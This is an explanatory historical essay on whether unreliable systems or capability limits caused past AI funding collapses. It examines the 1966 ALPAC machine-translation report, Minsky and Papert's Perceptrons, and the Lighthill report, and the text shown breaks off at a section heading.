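# Did unreliable systems or limited capabilities cause past collapses in AI funding?

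## What counts as a funding collapse, and how its cause can be tested

Funders have withdrawn large sums from artificial intelligence (AI) several times since the 1960s. People in the field call a period of sharply reduced funding and interest an AI winter. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the usual account of how one comes about. Apparent breakthroughs lead researchers to predict rapid success, governments and companies invest heavily, progress stalls, and funding drops sharply.

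The expert systems of the 1980s don't fit that account well. An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions by applying hand-written if-then rules. The best known, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into plans for building them. DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, the historian Thomas Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. Yet the industry that sold expert systems to other customers still collapsed.

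Several explanations are compatible with that. Other companies' systems may have made too many mistakes, or cost too much to keep correct. Hand-written rules may have been unable to do what buyers wanted. Or funding may have fallen for reasons that had little to do with how the systems performed. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting how investors will react if large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text) stay unreliable, because the 1980s are a precedent only under some of these explanations.

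### The episodes

- 1966: ALPAC, a US scientific committee, reports unfavourably on machine translation, and American funding for it dries up.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of an early kind of neural network.
- 1973: Britain's Science Research Council publishes the Lighthill report, a critical survey of AI research. By this date Congress has also restricted DARPA, the US defence research agency and the largest early funder of AI (called ARPA before 1972), to work with a military purpose.
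- Mid-1970s: DARPA withdraws from research on speech understanding.
- 1987: The market collapses for Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time. At the end of the year DARPA gives up on the self-driving vehicle that was the flagship of its Strategic Computing programme.
- Late 1980s to early 1990s: Vendors of expert systems shrink or close, and many companies abandon the systems they had been running.

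Historians disagree about which of these periods were winters. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the 1970s were not one. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 conference panel, when AI was still attracting a lot of money. At the panel, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing fails, the Japanese government stops funding computing, every start-up fails, large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI.

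Real withdrawals of AI funding have been less uniform than the one in McDermott's scenario, where all funders leave at once. In South Korea, for example, AI funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM. A narrower term than "winter" is therefore more useful. A *funding collapse* is a large, lasting withdrawal of money by a particular group of funders from a particular kind of AI. Using the term requires specifying which funders withdrew and what they stopped funding.

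### Who was paying

In its first decades, AI depended heavily on research agencies such as DARPA and the Science Research Council. These agencies seek new knowledge or, in a defence agency's case, eventual military use, rather than a financial return. They spend public money under rules that legislators can change. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. AI had produced little with clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors.

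Venture capital firms, stock market investors, and large companies that bought shares in start-ups invested in AI vendors for growth and profit. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis that draws on more than twenty industry interviews, describes how this conflicted with customers' needs. Venture capitalists pressed expert system firms to sell products, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make while a consulting business grows only by hiring. But customers needed consultants to get the software working. A vendor could therefore meet its customers' needs and still be a poor investment. Opinion about AI as an investment also changed faster than the technology could have. By Phillips's account, the San Francisco Chronicle reported in February 1985 that AI was out of favour with venture capital, and that August that it was among the likeliest areas of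 fast growth.

Companies that bought and ran systems were also funders, and they cared about whether a system solved a problem quickly and cheaply. They had to connect the program to their existing databases and find staff to maintain it, and failing at either could end a project even when the program's answers were good. Buyers are the funders who see a system's errors day by day, so their behaviour is the best evidence about reliability. It is also the hardest evidence to assign a date to, because companies seldom announce that they have stopped updating a program.

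So the groups can leave at different times and for different reasons, but they do not act independently. When DARPA cut its research spending in the late 1980s, it removed a large part of the AI vendors' market, and Phillips thinks the vendors had grown too dependent on government clients to adjust easily. The falling sales that an investor saw would have been partly the result of DARPA's cut. Some funders also belonged to more than one group. DEC, for example, ran XCON and in 1984 paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group, a vendor. If one group's departure set off the others, three departures in a row are weaker evidence against a technology than three independent ones would be.

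### Failures of the system

A *reliability failure* occurs when a system can do its task but makes errors too often, or too unpredictably, for people to use it as intended. For example, a smoke alarm may detect smoke well but also go off whenever someone makes toast, so the household takes the battery out.

In a *maintenance failure*, the system works at first, but keeping it correct as the world changes costs more than its owner can or will pay. For example, a car's built-in navigation may be accurate when the car is bought but out of date five years later, because new roads have opened and the owner won't pay for a map update. Engineers have long distinguished reliability from maintainability. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues list them as separate attributes of dependability in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. For a funder, the two problems differ partly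 in when they appear. Frequent errors tend to show up in early use, whereas the cost of upkeep becomes clear only after a system has been running for some time.

A *capability limit* is a task that the methods of the day could not do at all, however carefully anyone engineered them. For example, a metal detector cannot find a wooden chest. A *theoretical limit* is a capability limit that follows from a proof or a general argument about the method. For example, a theorem about curved surfaces implies that no flat map of the world, however well printed, can show every distance to the same scale, though a globe can. Such a proof rules out a method but leaves the task open, which is easy to forget when someone cites one as a reason to stop funding a whole field.

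### Causes outside the system

Funding can also fall while the systems work as well as they ever did, most plainly when customers switch to a cheaper substitute. Senator (2026) recounts in *Implications for AI Research* that Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers than the Lisp machine makers had, and the specialised machines could not keep up.

Funding may fall because a sponsor changes its policy. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the restriction on DARPA came out of a Vietnam-era worry that the military was gaining too much power over university research. That worry would have existed even if every AI program had worked.

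Tight credit may cause a funding collapse. When borrowing becomes expensive, or investors become fearful in general, they sell risky holdings of every kind, including young AI firms. If this is the explanation, similar firms in other lines of business should have suffered too. In the 1980s, relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables, resembled expert systems in that they came out of university and industrial laboratories and were sold to large companies by start-ups with close university ties. The database start-ups thrived. Haigh, who draws the comparison in Communications of the ACM, uses it to argue that most companies could not build the skills that expert systems demanded. The comparison also makes tight credit a weak explanation for the collapse of expert system vendors, since tight credit should have hurt the database start-ups too.

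The last rival explanation is that the promises were too large for any system to meet. Forecasts made in 1986 put the 1990 AI market at $2 billion to $12 billion, while actual revenues averaged around $400 million, by Phillips's figures. Better software would presumably have sold more, but sales would have had to be five times as large to reach even the lowest forecast. An investor who had paid a price based on the highest forecast would have lost money on almost any program anyone could have written.

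### Four tests

*Did funding fall before or after people knew of the failure?* If it fell before, the failure did not cause the fall, unless funders saw the failure coming. If it fell after, the length of the delay matters. Funders who kept paying for years after learning of a fault evidently tolerated it, so something else had probably changed by the time they stopped. Different groups also learn of a failure at different times. A company that runs a system may learn of its errors within weeks, while a shareholder in the vendor may hear nothing until sales fall.

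*Did the system meet its written target?* A contract or programme plan sets the standard before anyone has an interest in changing it. If a project met its target and still lost its funding, policy or price is the likelier cause. A missed target needs closer examination, because the target may have been impossible. For much of the 1960s, ARPA supported its favoured laboratories without requiring specific deliverables, so historians have to compare results with what researchers told newspapers, which is a much looser standard.

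*What reason did the people who made the decision give?* Their stated reason is the most direct evidence, but it can mislead badly. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used James Lighthill's papers to show that the Science Research Council had given the Lighthill report a preliminary steer, although the report passed for the independent judgement of an eminent mathematician. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and adds that the council was worried about cost. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and says the council commissioned the report to justify taking money away from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. Agar also argues that Lighthill's criticisms followed from a principle he had held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. The criticisms may therefore have been sincere without being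 the reason the funding was cut. A public reason deserves more weight when private letters or the order of events support it.

*Would the money have stayed if someone had fixed the fault and nothing else had changed?* Of the four questions, this comes closest to what "cause" means, but historical records can't answer it directly. Lisp machines are an easy case. Even if every expert system running on one in 1987 had been free of errors, customers could still have got the same performance from a cheaper machine, so the fix would not have saved the manufacturers. Most cases are harder and require comparison with a similar system that lacked the fault, or with another funder who faced the same fault and kept paying. The question can also mislead when two causes were each sufficient, because removing either one alone changes nothing, and a careless historian will conclude that neither mattered.

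### Where reliability and capability overlap

All of this assumes that people can agree on what the fault was. With expert systems they often could not, because the most common complaint was brittleness, which can be seen as either unreliability or limited capability. A brittle system fails abruptly on cases just outside those its builders had in mind. Senator writes that results became "unreliable at best" at the edge of a system's knowledge. Mitchell traces brittleness to a lack of common sense, which the experts who supplied the rules used without realizing it and so never included in them.

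A hospital program might have good rules for bacterial infections but name a bacterium even when a patient's fever has some other cause. A doctor and a researcher could describe this error differently and both be right. The doctor would call the program unreliable, because it was right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday and gave no warning of the difference. The researcher would say its capabilities are limited, because it contains nothing about other illnesses.

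A workable rule is to classify an error by what could have fixed it. An error is a reliability failure if better engineering or maintenance of the same method could have removed it, and a capability limit if only a different method could have. Errors caused by neglected upkeep are therefore reliability failures, and they count as "maintenance failures" when a remedy was available but the owner could not or would not pay for it.

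The rule has to apply to the whole class of errors that put users off. One more if-then rule can fix almost any single mistake, including the one about the feverish patient, so judging mistakes one at a time would imply that no expert system ever met a capability limit. The Cyc project comes close to an experiment on whether adding rules can fix a whole class of errors. Its founder, Doug Lenat, set out to give a program everyday knowledge by having people write it down, and estimated that an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the grand vision did not materialise, at least partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. This is fairly good evidence that the lack of common sense was a capability limit of hand-written rules. By contrast, a missing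 rule about a new model of disk drive was a reliability failure, because an afternoon's work might have fixed it.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability from capability differently. They study current AI agents, which are systems based on language models that carry out tasks in many steps. They define reliability by behaviour alone: whether an agent acts the same way from run to run, copes with small changes in its surroundings, signals when it is likely to fail, and does limited harm when it does. They treat these qualities as independent of raw capability. One of their measures takes the share of runs, *p*, on which an agent succeeds at a task, and averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds on half its runs at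 every task scores 0.

That measure is useful to a buyer deciding how far to trust an agent, but less useful for explaining why a funder left, because a system that has reached a capability limit may fail with perfect consistency. The remedy rule is also hard to apply to neural networks, because it is unclear whether a larger network trained on more data is the same method better engineered. Mitchell reported in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data would give such networks real understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. The systems of the 1970s and 1980s are easier to judge, because their successors either fixed the errors with the same method or had to use a different one.

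## Machine translation and the ALPAC report of 1966

One public demonstration won machine translation much of its early funding. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. One translation read, "The quality of coal is determined by calory content." Leon Dostert of Georgetown University had set up the project with IBM, and his colleague Paul Garvin supplied its 250 word stems and endings and its six rules. Each stem or ending had at most two English translations. The rules used codes attached to nearby words to choose between translations or to reverse the order of two words.

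Dostert told the reporters that computers might be translating important subjects in several languages within five years, perhaps three. The system gave little support for that forecast. John Hutchins shows in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the sentences on general topics worked only because Garvin had coded the words specifically for those sentences. When a full research project began at Georgetown, its staff studied the coding for a few months, then dropped it. But the demonstration attracted money. The CIA, whose director was a friend of Dostert's, sent Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation (NSF), and nearly $1.5 million after that.

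Federal agencies had spent $19.8 million on machine translation and related work by 1965, according to *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The Defense Department supplied $11.9 million, including $9.6 million from the Air Force. The NSF supplied $6.6 million, and the CIA gave $1.3 million in direct grants. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) puts the true figure nearer $12–13 million, because much of the Air Force money probably went on computer equipment and one large NSF project had little to do with translation.

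### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician whom MIT had hired in 1951 to survey the field, wrote a year before the demonstration that fully automatic, highly accurate translation seemed out of the question in the near future (Bar-Hillel, 1953). He gave his best-known reason for doubting it in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960).

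Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A program translating "The box was in the pen" has to choose between them, because other languages seldom use one word for both. If the sentence comes from a story in which Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it, every reader chooses the enclosure.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, expected that a program could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows a good deal. People choose the playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which the story doesn't mention. Word associations don't help, because a program that took "pen" near "inkstand" to mean the writing tool would get "The pen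 was in the inkstand" right but misread "The inkstand was in the pen".

Colleagues answered that someone could give the machine the facts. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia. Even that would not be enough, because people also infer facts they have never memorized. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer draw such inferences when a person would.

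Despite its title, the paper contains a general argument and an engineering forecast rather than a proof. The argument, that neighbouring words alone cannot settle every meaning, sets a theoretical limit on programs that use only those words. The forecast was that nobody could supply the missing knowledge. Later systems confirmed the argument and refuted the forecast. Large language models learn much ordinary knowledge from their training text, so nobody has to write the encyclopedia. Current ones interpret "pen" as a playpen in Bar-Hillel's sentence and in new sentences built the same way. But that took about half a century, so a funder in 1960 would have lost little by believing the forecast.

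Bar-Hillel was ready to assume that such sentences were rare in some scientific writing, and that whole articles might contain none. But as long as they turned up occasionally, anyone promising translations of human quality would have to employ an editor. A wrong translation can read well, so the editor has to check every sentence. A capability limit that affects a few sentences therefore adds a labour cost to all of them, much as it does now for companies that check the output of language models. Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to accept the need for an editor and build partly automated translation services, which he thought were already feasible.

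### What ALPAC measured

The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF jointly funded a committee to advise them. It first met in April 1964, with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chair. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, and Oettinger (1963) had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique. The committee therefore knew the subject well, but some members had already made up their minds about part of it.

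ALPAC reasoned that an agency could fund machine translation research either for its scientific interest or because it promised cheaper or better translation soon. It concluded that agencies had spent most of the money for the second reason, and it judged the field on that basis.

ALPAC first examined the need for machine translation. In 1953 Bar-Hillel had described a severe shortage of people who could translate scientific material and called it a strong incentive for research, but ALPAC found a surplus of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government translation bureau, had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. The US Employment Service in Washington had more than 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, which limited what even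 a perfect machine could save.

The best evidence on cost came from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, where editors corrected a computer's translations. This cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overheads and equipment. The division's own translators cost $40, outside contractors $33, and JPRS the equivalent of $21.60. Machine-translated documents took 109 days on average, whereas a contractor needed about 75 days for one of typical length and JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days. The delay came from queues for editing and production, not from the computer, and those two stages accounted for over 70% of the cost.

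To test whether correcting machine output was faster than translating, the committee asked 23 translators to translate one passage from a Russian book and correct a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. However, the four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when correcting, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5.

ALPAC also drew on a reading test in which the American Institutes for Research compared readers of machine output with readers of ordinary human translations of the same documents.

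| Version read | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Editing removed most of the loss in accuracy, but in the earth sciences it did almost nothing for comprehension.

For a second test, the psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, had 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian rate sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. Three human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and three machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with some machine sentences scoring higher than some human ones, so a reader could not assume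 that the rest of a page would be as clear as its opening.

### One cost comparison, step by step

Unedited machine output was much cheaper, so ALPAC asked whether it still saved money once readers' extra time was included. Its formula takes the cost of human translation per 1,000 Russian words and subtracts the cost of machine translation and the value of all readers' extra time.

1. JPRS charged $16 per 1,000 English words. A Russian text grows by a factor of 1.35 in English, so the human translation cost $21.60.
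2. The machine translation cost $4.09 for typing the Russian in, $3.21 for the computer and $0.33 for typing the English out, or $7.63 in all. Before anyone read it, the machine had saved $13.97.
3. The committee assumed 0.08 hours to read the human version and 0.16 hours to read the machine version. At $10 an hour, the extra 0.08 hours cost $0.80 per reader.
4. The saving disappears when $0.80 times the number of readers reaches $13.97, which happens between the 17th and the 18th reader.

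One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations. With 175 readers, machine translation costs $126.03 more per 1,000 words than human translation (the report prints $127.03, an arithmetical error). ALPAC also miscalculated the hourly wage, using $60 a day when $12,000 a year over 220 working days is about $55. Correcting the wage and the rounded reading times moves the break-even point only to between 18 and 19 readers.

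The assumption about reading speed matters far more. ALPAC took its doubled reading time from Carroll's experiment, in which students timed themselves reading and rating single sentences in random order. In the other test, which used whole documents, readers of unedited output were only 21% slower. If reading takes 21% longer, the extra time costs about 17 cents per reader, and the machine stays cheaper up to about 83 readers. At 175 readers it costs about $15 more than human translation, instead of $126 more. The calculation also assumes that every copy was read in full, which favors human translation, but it leaves out the cost of misunderstandings, which would have counted against the machine. The comparison is therefore good evidence that unedited output was a poor choice for widely read documents, but weak evidence that it was a poor choice for a paper one scientist wanted to skim.

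### What the agencies cut, and when

The committee submitted its findings in August 1965, and the report came out in November 1966. Funding had already fallen by then. Nelson (1967), in a news report for Science, wrote that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and reducing funds for four or five years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963.

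ALPAC's list of payments shows that the CIA and the Air Force, which wanted translations to read, had begun to cut their funding while the NSF, which paid for science, was still increasing its own. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It jumped to $2 million in 1964, the year the Ohio system came into full operation, and dropped to $680,000 in 1965. NSF grants, added up by date, rose from about $650,000 in 1961 to about $1.5 million in 1964. This difference is roughly what one would expect if poor output was driving users away. The Air Force's 1964 increase fits that explanation less well, though it may reflect the cost of putting one system into service.

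The decline became general after 1966, though Wayne State University kept its project going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins judges that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years.

ALPAC wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting useful translations from it. It did not ask for a general withdrawal from research on language. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five centres, more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. The committee also recommended practical help for human translators. It was impressed by a German military agency where translators worked from a glossary of the technical terms in each text. Those without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer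 errors.

### Objections to the report

Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, complained to Nelson that the committee had never discussed the subject with the project's members and had not properly studied the places that used machine translation. One was Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used unedited translations from Russian over the previous two years. An official there said they were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". The translations were no cheaper than human ones, but they came much sooner. ALPAC had found only two attempts to give analysts unedited output, and called both unsatisfactory. Oak Ridge is a counterexample, but it was small, and its scientists had chosen to use the service. Macdonald also predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years, which was much too optimistic.

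Hutchins objects that ALPAC considered only the American government's need to read Russian. A country with one dominant language and plenty of cheap translators is a poor place to gauge demand for machine translation, and the committee ignored commerce and industry, where the need to translate between many languages was growing. Hutchins also thinks it unfair that ALPAC printed output from general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, beside smoother sentences from the Georgetown demonstration, which its designers had built to handle a small set of sentences. Both criticisms seem right, but they don't affect the finding that corrected machine output cost more than JPRS translations. Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor and did not appear to justify the money.

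Later events support the charge about uses. The Air Force installed a new system, Systran, in 1970, and the European Commission did the same in 1976. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and leave little room for ambiguity.

### Why the money left

The first of the four tests, the order of events, rules out the simplest version of the theoretical explanation. Bar-Hillel stated his doubts in 1953 and his argument by 1960, yet the NSF kept increasing its grants for years afterwards. Funders who knew the argument evidently did not think it was reason enough to stop.

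The Ohio system met its written target. In 1962 an Air Force advisory board asked for a system that could translate at least 100,000 words of Russian a day, and in the summer of 1964 the Ohio system averaged 103,146. But the target included no quality standard, and the field was still far from its larger aim of producing English that nobody could tell from an American scientist's.

ALPAC's stated reasons were cost, quality and the lack of any need. Its chapter on the state of machine translation includes the theoretical argument only in a quotation from Victor Yngve of MIT, who wrote that the work had met a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it translated. The committee then added, "Perhaps our attitude might be different if there were some pressing need". It probably would not have written that if it had thought the barrier was decisive by itself.

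Machine translation would very probably have kept its funding if its quality alone had been fixed, because good unedited output at $7.63 would have undercut JPRS by almost two thirds. But the funding might also have survived with the quality unchanged if human translators had been scarce. The errors ended the funding because correcting them cost more than hiring a person to translate the Russian from scratch.

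Machine translation therefore failed mainly because its output was poor and expensive to correct. The theoretical argument was secondary, but it gave funders a reason not to wait for improvement. The types of error support this conclusion. In an IBM study of four machine-translated articles, words with several meanings were the largest class of correction in three. In a larger study of the Ohio system, by the consultants Arthur D. Little, the largest class was missing words, more than half of them "a", "an" or "the". Fixing some of these errors required the knowledge that Bar-Hillel described, but many needed only better grammar rules and bigger dictionaries.

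Whether the underlying fault was unreliability or limited capability depends on how the translations were used. The old method could not match human translation without correction, a capability limit that only a different method removed. Where specialists needed only a rough translation, better engineering of the old method was enough for some buyers. Systran's precursor, for example, drew heavily on the Georgetown system.

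## Perceptrons, the Lighthill report and the argument from theoretical limits

Bar-Hillel's argument was only a secondary cause of the cuts to machine translation, but popular accounts treat theoretical arguments as the main cause of two later setbacks for AI. In the United States, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what a simple neural network could not do in 1969, and research on neural networks shrank. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill argued in 1973 that much of AI had run into a mathematical obstacle, and the Science Research Council, which funded most university science, lost confidence in the field.

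*Perceptrons* and the Lighthill report are the best evidence that theoretical limits can reduce funding. Funding fell after a limit became known, and neural networks revived in the 1980s once researchers had found a way around the limit. But even a correct theorem explains a loss of funding only if funders knew of the limit before they withdrew and withdrew because of it.

### A proof in four inequalities

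A perceptron is a simple neural network that gives yes-or-no answers. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results to a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Frank Rosenblatt, who worked in a laboratory funded by the US Navy, introduced the perceptron in 1958. He had it learn by adjusting the weights after each mistake.

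The early theory was encouraging. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that if some set of weights classifies every example correctly with a margin γ, Rosenblatt's learning rule finds a correct set after at most (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the size of the largest input. If R is 10 and γ is 1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes before it gets every example right.

For some tasks, however, no correct set of weights exists. The simplest is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the right answer is yes if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, give the standard proof, which needs one inequality for each combination of inputs:

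1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give no, so b < 0.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give yes, so w₁ + b > 0.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give yes, so w₂ + b > 0.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give no, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which is the same as w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. The first inequality makes −b positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too. That contradicts the fourth inequality, so no weights can satisfy all four. A perceptron of this kind can get at most three of the four cases right.

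A network with a second layer can compute XOR correctly in all four cases. In the first layer, one unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5, and another outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5. Otherwise, each outputs 0. A unit in the second layer subtracts the second output from the first, and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 if not.

### What Minsky and Papert left open

Minsky and Papert's theorems went well beyond XOR. Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to part of an image, that fed the adjustable weights. A detector connected to both inputs makes XOR easy, so Minsky and Papert asked how much of the image the detectors had to cover. A machine can tell whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector covers the whole image. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs detectors that cover more points as the image gets larger.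 Adding detectors that each cover only a small part doesn't help.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several adjustable layers. They guessed that extending perceptrons this way would be "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting the guess was an important research problem. Many people later remembered the guess as one of their theorems.

The practical obstacle was training networks with a hidden layer, because Rosenblatt's rule doesn't specify which hidden unit to adjust when the network makes a mistake. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. It became widely known after a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart and colleagues, and it worked well enough to revive the field.

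Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest later proved that training even a three-unit neural network can be hard. Deciding whether such a network can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case without the time needed increasing enormously as the problem gets larger. But the proof came two decades too late to explain the decline, when research on neural networks was growing. Researchers could continue despite the result because it concerns the worst cases, and many practical cases are much easier.

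### Before or after the book?

Several of the main groups had changed direction before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to signal filtering in the mid-1960s, after failing to find a good way to train networks with several layers. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had built perceptron-like machines for the US Army, but in 1966 it began ARPA-funded work on a mobile robot that reasoned with symbols. Minsky and Papert wrote in a later edition of *Perceptrons* that progress had nearly stopped by the time the book first came out. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the other groups' choices support the claim.

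This evidence is weaker than ALPAC's list of payments because it shows what researchers chose to work on, not what agencies paid. Minsky and Papert had also discussed their results for some years before publication, so those results may have had some influence before 1969. But the dates do rule out the popular story that a thriving, well-funded field collapsed when *Perceptrons* appeared.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, writing in Social Studies of Science, better explains how that story arose. Researchers at the time interpreted the proofs in several ways. The view that neural networks had to be abandoned became the official one because of the rise of the rival symbolic approach, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. That view helped to legitimize symbolic AI's authorities and its system for allocating resources.

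Other evidence fits this. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that all four AI researchers who won early Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, favoured the symbolic approach. Between them they founded the three leading AI laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, all of which had won large ARPA grants by the 1970s. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on the history of AI as a brand, Haigh adds that leading textbooks had dropped neural networks altogether by the early 1980s. This preference for symbolic AI changed what Rosen's group was funded to do in 1966, but the group did not run out of money.

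Neural networks therefore lost their funding largely to a competitor. A capability limit also contributed, because nobody knew how to train several layers, and the competitor would have looked less attractive if someone had found a good method in 1965. But the theorems concerned a single adjustable layer and did not show that training several was impossible.

### Lighthill's three categories

Brian Flowers, who headed the Science Research Council, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh was pressing for a PDP-10, the expensive American computer that most US researchers used. Lighthill, a Cambridge specialist in fluid dynamics, had no background in AI and said so openly. He billed the council for 39 days' work, according to archives cited by Agar. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill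 Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in particular jobs, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, built models to compare with data from neurobiology and psychology.
- Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Its programs imitated human abilities such as playing chess, stacking blocks or holding a conversation, without doing a useful job.

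He thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped. A could meet the standards of engineering, and C those of biology. B could be justified only by what it contributed to A and C, and he thought it contributed little. Without B, A and C were unrelated subjects that shared the name AI. He predicted that over the next 25 years A would merge with engineering and C with biology, while B lost prestige and then funding. He was addressing the people who controlled the funding, so his prediction could itself lead them to cut it.

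Lighthill judged category A by whether AI did better than ordinary engineering, and he gave a good example of why it might not. A British company had built an automatic landing system for aircraft by conventional methods, and the regulator had demanded proof of a failure rate below one in ten million before certifying it. Lighthill rarely discusses reliability elsewhere. His main complaint was that general-purpose AI programs could not do the harder tasks at all.

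### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill named one general cause for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs searched for a solution by listing the possible first steps, then the possible second steps after each, and so on until some sequence reached the goal. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

If a program has 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second, far faster than anything available in 1973, would need about 3,200 years. A computer a thousand times faster would need about three years, but adding three more steps would bring the time back to 3,200 years. In chess, with about 35 legal moves at each turn and games of about 80 turns, there are around 10¹²³ possible games.

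Programmers could avoid most of this work with heuristics, rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising choices. If a heuristic discards all but two of the ten choices at each step, only 2²⁰ sequences remain, or about a million, but it may discard the right sequence. Lighthill also stressed that heuristics came from people. A chess program judged positions using human chess knowledge, and the computer supplied only speed.

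He concluded that programs succeeded when their builders put in a lot of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem, and failed when they were meant to be general. His example of success was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. DENDRAL was an early expert system, the kind of program that companies bought in the 1980s, so an investor who took this theory seriously in 1973 had a reason to fund expert systems rather than give up on AI altogether.

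The combinatorial explosion limited some tasks more than others. Lighthill found it discouraging that after 25 years chess programs played only as well as a good club player. In 1997, at the end of the period his forecast covered, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Like the earlier programs, it searched ahead and scored positions with human knowledge, but it had far faster hardware. The explosion therefore did not prevent chess programs from reaching champion level through better engineering of the same method.

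Lighthill greatly admired a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but he pointed out that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about the blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the program to a much wider range of subjects. Nobody did extend Winograd's method that far, and the large language models that can now discuss almost anything work quite differently.

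### The replies

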